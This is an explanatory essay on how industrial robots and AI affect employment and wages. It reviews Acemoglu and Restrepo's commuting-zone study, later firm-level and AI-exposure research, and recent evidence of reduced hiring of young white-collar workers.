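Most studies of individual firms find that those adopting robots go on to employ more people, but the industry as a whole can still lose jobs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm with 100 workers buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 104 workers. Its competitors lose 2% of their 400 jobs, or eight, as customers leave. The industry then has four fewer jobs than before.

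*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found both gains and losses in hours worked in Dutch data for 2009–2020. Firms that adopted robots increased total hours by 4.3% relative to similar firms, while their output rose by about 15%. Among firms without robots, hours fell by 6% when the share of their industry's sales going to robot users rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between firms). Only 218 of about 47,000 firms adopted robots, so even modest losses among the rest could outweigh the gains. The study does not combine the two effects into a total for the industry or the country.

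Within the adopting firms, hourly wages fell by about 5% for blue-collar workers in routine jobs and rose by about 3.5% for everyone else. Much of this gap arose because the firms already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots could not do. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same workers over time, the loss shrank to about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero, and the gain to 1.5%. Routine workers still lost 2.3% relative to colleagues in the same firm. The study found no clear effect on whether existing employees kept their jobs, possibly because Dutch law makes dismissals difficult.

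Growing firms may also buy more robots. A manufacturer with a surge in orders needs both workers and machines, so hiring and automation rise together even if the machines reduce the number of people needed. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues examined this possibility in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (2023), using data on 57,110 French manufacturers between 1994 and 2013, 859 of which imported robots. In a simple comparison, importing robots was associated with about 11% more employment. But the importers had been growing faster than other firms for five years beforehand, and their lead in employment gradually disappeared after the robots arrived.

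To separate the effect of robots from that of rising demand, Bonfiglioli and colleagues identified firms that were likely to automate whether or not their sales were growing. These firms started with many workers in replaceable jobs and belonged to industries where robots were practical. Their employment fell relative to that of other firms. The data exclude France's two largest car makers, an important gap in a study of robots, but the result is a good reason not to treat the growth of firms that adopt robots as proof that robots create jobs.

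These studies make a national job loss in the United States plausible, but they don't measure it. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested in 2017 that comparisons between countries could test this more directly. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels had already compared industries across countries, and Dauth and colleagues describe the result as higher productivity with no effect on total employment. The direction of the national effect is therefore less certain than the 2020 estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot suggests.

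### The forecasts for 2025

Acemoglu and Restrepo also used their national estimate to project the effects of robots from 2015 to 2025 under two scenarios from the Boston Consulting Group. In the aggressive one, the world's stock of robots quadruples. They calculated that this would add 5.25 robots per thousand American workers, lowering the employment-to-population ratio by one percentage point and wage growth by two. In the conservative one, the stock slightly less than triples, and the losses are 0.6 points and 1%. The 2017 version of the paper put the employment loss in the aggressive scenario at 0.94 to 1.76 points.

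The number of industrial robots worldwide grew about as fast as in the conservative scenario. It roughly tripled between the mid-2010s and the mid-2020s, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

The United States appears to have fallen well short of the aggressive scenario. That scenario's increase of 5.25 robots per thousand workers is three times 1.75, so it seems to be based on a starting level of about 1.75 that quadrupled along with the world's stock. Acemoglu and colleagues report 149 robots per 10,000 American industrial workers in 2014 and 255 in 2020, an increase of 71%. If industry's share of the workforce stayed the same, that added about 1.2 robots per thousand workers. Even if growth had continued at the same rate until 2025, the total increase since 2014 would have been about three, close to the conservative scenario.

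Three more robots per thousand workers would imply a loss of about 0.6 percentage points if each still had the effect estimated for 1990–2007. But Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a smaller effect on local employment for the period up to 2014, and several studies of later years found gains. They had warned in both versions of the paper that employment and wages might respond differently once robots became widespread.

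## What the study contributed to the debate on AI and jobs

"Robots and Jobs" gave the debate on AI a framework that weighs the displacement of workers against productivity gains, a method that compares commuting zones, and an estimate of jobs lost per robot. Economists have applied the framework and the method to AI with some success. They can't apply the estimate, because AI has no unit equivalent to one robot.

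### Automation that saves too little

In the study's model, machines only slightly cheaper than workers do the most harm. Acemoglu and Restrepo later called them "so-so" technologies, and Acemoglu now makes the same argument about AI. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his view that automation brings large productivity gains only when machines are much cheaper or better than people. In a hypothetical case, a company replaces 100 call-center workers with software that saves 5% after the costs of installing it and correcting its mistakes. The 100 workers need new jobs, but customers' bills hardly change, so there is little extra spending to create those jobs.

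Acemoglu would prefer AI that lets people do things they could not do before. He mentions podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. In a July 2026 essay, he suggests a tool that predicts where students will struggle, so that teachers can help them (in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化*, 2026). The model in "Robots and Jobs" leaves out new tasks of this kind, so it cannot show how many jobs they might add.

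### Acemoglu's forecast for AI

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used a task model to forecast how much AI would add to the economy over ten years. The paper first circulated in 2024. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting, which gives

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu expects firms to automate about 5% of tasks profitably, and total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labor and capital) to rise by about 0.55% over the decade. These figures imply an average cost saving of about 11% on the automated tasks. He expects GDP to rise by 1% to 1.5%, more than productivity, because firms would also invest more.

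The formula multiplies two inputs, so the result is sensitive to progress in AI. If AI affected 10% of tasks and saved 22% on each, the gain would be 2.2%, four times as large. Acemoglu took his inputs from existing studies of what AI could do and how much time it saved, and models have improved a great deal since then. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) cite tests in which experienced workers judged whether AI answers to job tasks were good enough to use. Models released between 2023 and 2025 passed about 60% of the time on average, while the leading models of late 2025 passed about 70%.

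In June 2026, Acemoglu repeated both figures from his forecast, and in his July essay he again estimated that AI could fully replace less than 5% of work within ten years. He argues that businesses take decades to reorganize around a new technology, as they did with electricity. He also cites the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95% accurate in 1997 but brought consumers little benefit over the next two decades.

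These are good reasons to expect a delay between AI being able to do something and firms using it to do so. But Acemoglu also told Lichtenberg that very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near. His forecast therefore depends on a judgment about AI progress as well as on economics, and that judgment looks less likely to be right than it did in 2024. The forecast runs to about 2034, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

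Nor would a small productivity gain be good news for workers if it came from "so-so" automation.

### AI exposure in the same commuting zones

Nobody counts AI systems the way the International Federation of Robotics counts robots, so economists who want to repeat the commuting-zone comparison need another measure. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used the growth of jobs that require AI-related software. From 157 software titles that employers often ask for, they selected 54 used for machine learning or handling large datasets. They then identified 19 occupations that call for at least two of these titles and draw on training in computing, mathematics, statistics or operations research. The list includes data scientists, software developers and database administrators.

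Bonfiglioli and colleagues measured a zone's AI adoption by the growth of these occupations over a decade, relative to the zone's total employment in 2000. Their instrument combined the national growth of these occupations in 188 industries with each zone's industry mix in 1980. They studied the decades 2000–2010 and 2010–2020 in the same 722 zones as "Robots and Jobs", and controlled for Chinese imports and industrial robots.

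In a zone with average AI adoption, the employment-to-population ratio grew by 0.6 percentage points less than it would have without AI. If 50% to 60% of residents have jobs, the estimate implies roughly three local jobs lost for every additional worker in the 19 occupations. People without degrees and production workers lost the most, while employment rose among the top tenth of earners and in science and engineering occupations. Unlike robots, AI spread mainly through services. The estimate stays negative when the tenth of industries with the fastest growth in AI-related jobs is excluded, so software companies alone do not explain it.

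The measure is the weak point, because growth in the 19 occupations may reflect ordinary information technology as much as AI. They include web developers, network administrators and help-desk staff, and Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that they make up nearly the whole official category of computer and mathematical occupations. Bonfiglioli and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only data scientists and when they controlled for other information technology, which reduces this concern. But their estimate more than doubles when they add their full set of controls, so its size is uncertain.

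Huang, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, instead used the share of firms in each industry that had adopted AI, according to a 2021 Census Bureau survey. Her design is closer to the original because her instrument combines AI adoption in European industries with each zone's industry mix in 1990. Between 2010 and 2021, the employment ratio fell by 1.25 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of AI exposure than in one at the 25th, and wages fell by 3% more.

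The losses were largest in manufacturing and low-skill services, and men lost more than women. This pattern closely resembles the effect of robots, possibly because Huang's definition of AI includes machine vision and automated guided vehicles. Factories and warehouses use both, so her measure may partly capture the automation of manual work, even though she controls for industrial robots.

Huang also used a model to estimate national effects from local ones. In the model, one more AI-using firm per thousand changes the national employment ratio by between −0.20 and +0.15 percentage points, depending on how much money AI saves. With a saving of 27%, the ratio rises by 0.14 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed a similar saving for robots, 30%, but their model showed employment falling. Whether national employment rises or falls therefore depends on how an economist models the rest of the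 economy, as well as on the technology.

The size of Huang's national effects is hard to believe. The same additional firm per thousand raises national output by 2.3% to 5.5%, so ten more firms per thousand would raise it by 23% to 55% if the effect scaled proportionally.

Both studies show that the method works for technologies other than robots, and both find local losses. But their data end around 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so they provide little evidence about the AI that most people now worry about.

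### Scoring what machines could do

Many other researchers score occupations by how much of the work a machine could do. In the 2020 version of "Robots and Jobs", Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote that such approaches are "not informative about the equilibrium impact of automation", because they ignore how other industries and occupations respond. For example, a score might show that software can do most of a bookkeeper's tasks, but not whether cheaper bookkeeping would lead more small businesses to buy it or whether former bookkeepers would find other work.

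Sartor and colleagues' October 2026 paper on robotics shows how researchers build a score like this. They used a language model to extract 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects or moving over rough ground, from 78 documents. Another language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of 52 human abilities in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Adding up the ratings gives each ability a total, and an occupation's score is the weighted average

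exposure = sum of (ability's total × its weight in the job) / sum of the weights

where the weight reflects how important the ability is in that job and how much of it the job requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manual dexterity has a total of 10 and written comprehension a total of 2. A job that gives dexterity three times the weight of writing scores (3 × 10 + 2) / 4 = 8, and a job with the opposite weights scores 4.

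Pile-driver operators have the highest robotics exposure of 774 occupations, followed by sewing machine operators and people who sew by hand. Truck drivers and airline pilots are also in the top 20. University teachers and telemarketers are at the bottom. Broad job families rank in almost the opposite order for robotics exposure as for exposure to AI language models (a correlation of −0.93). In New York City, 62% of workers are in industries with low robotics exposure and 58% are in industries with high AI exposure.

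These scores do not match where robots have been used. Three branches of textiles and clothing are among the 20 most exposed industries, yet Acemoglu and Restrepo found that textile makers used few robots. Car manufacturing, which had more robots than any other industry, is not in the top 20. Sartor and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound that does not account for cost, regulation or what robots can do today. The scores also do not show whether a robot would replace a worker or help one.

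Bonfiglioli and colleagues point out that earlier studies found no negative relationship between AI exposure scores and overall employment. They suggest that the scores identify jobs where people are likely to use AI, including many where it makes workers more productive. Acemoglu's forecast also uses exposure estimates, but to calculate productivity, for which a list of affected tasks and their cost savings is a reasonable starting point.

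### Why jobs lost per robot is a poor guide to AI

"Jobs lost per AI" has no clear meaning, because an AI model can serve millions of people at once, while a robot does a limited amount of work in one place.

The estimate that each additional robot eliminated six jobs locally, or 3.3 nationally, is a poor guide even to newer robots. It covers 1990 to 2007, when robots mostly welded, painted and moved parts, and the local effect was smaller in the data to 2014. Sartor and colleagues note that developers hope to build robots that adapt to new tasks and surroundings and take less time and skill to set up. Such robots would differ from the earlier ones in the work they replace and in what they cost.

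AI could cause larger job losses than industrial robots did, for several reasons. Industrial robots were few and many of them went to car plants, whereas AI affects office work in almost every industry. Sartor and colleagues estimate that 43% of workers are in industries with high exposure to AI, compared with 18% for robotics. A firm can also start using AI without buying a $44,000 machine and hiring a specialist to install it, so AI could spread faster and leave displaced workers less time to find or train for other jobs. Many office workers earn more than factory workers, so each lost job could also take more spending away from local shops and restaurants.

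Other differences could make the losses smaller. In the 2020 model, part of the savings from robots goes to the scarce specialists who install them. If AI is easier to supply, more of the savings should reach customers and increase demand. Falling costs make it worthwhile to automate more tasks, which displaces more people, but they also increase the savings on tasks that machines already do, which helps workers in the model.

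Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. This protects workers less than it seems to. If AI does a fifth of the work of five people, four people can do the rest, and the fifth person keeps a job only if the firm finds more work for them.

### What has happened to white-collar jobs

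*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research organization, and the group RAISE US. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the missing workers are people employers never hired, not people who lost their jobs.

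The fall of 700,000 is a measured change, but the shortfall of 1.5 million depends on the trend it is measured against. If white-collar employment had grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the expected number of jobs would now be about 700,000 lower, and almost half the gap would disappear. Earlier in 2026, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, estimated a shortfall twice as large. *Three Million Missing Jobs* measured the gap in finance, information, and professional and business services from their pre-pandemic trend.

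The report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The timing supports that caution. By February 2026 these office industries had been losing jobs on net for three years, and Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the decline began long before AI threatened more widespread job losses.

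Comparisons between workers with more and less exposure to AI are better evidence. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research summarizes payroll data in which employment of young workers fell in occupations exposed to AI, such as customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. A slump in demand for customer service would probably affect older workers too. But firms that need to cut back often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people whatever the reason for the cutbacks.

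Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found a 12% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 24 over ten quarters in the fifth of industry-and-state combinations most exposed to AI. He found that interest rates might account for up to a quarter of that fall. Another Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that new graduates with the most exposed majors had employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower at the start of their careers, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

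This is fairly strong evidence that something has reduced hiring of young people in jobs that AI can do, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause. Tucker found that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT came out, before most firms had time to reorganize their work around it. Employers may have held back because they expected AI to improve, or the end of the pandemic boom may have hit the same industries at the same time. Like the local estimates in "Robots and Jobs", these estimates measure relative losses, not national totals.

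The economics writer Noah Smith argues that automation has mostly complemented workers. The steady employment of older workers in exposed occupations and the gains Bonfiglioli and colleagues found among top earners both fit that view. But a tool can make an experienced employee more productive and still replace the beginner the firm would otherwise have hired. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in industries with widespread AI use was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. The share hardly changed across the broader economy.

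The Economic Policy Institute argued in 2024 that workers' bargaining power matters more than AI. The German evidence on robots gives this some support, since manufacturing losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions. But German plants protected their existing workers partly by hiring fewer young people, much as American employers seem to be doing now. Bargaining power may determine which workers are harmed by automation without preventing the harm. The American studies of AI do not compare workers with more and less bargaining power, so they cannot test the institute's claim.

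The workers at risk from AI are also different from the machinists, assemblers and welders whom robots mainly displaced in the 1990s and 2000s. They include graduates in white-collar jobs. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, about 63% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business or financial occupations, compared with 17% of workers of the same age without a degree.
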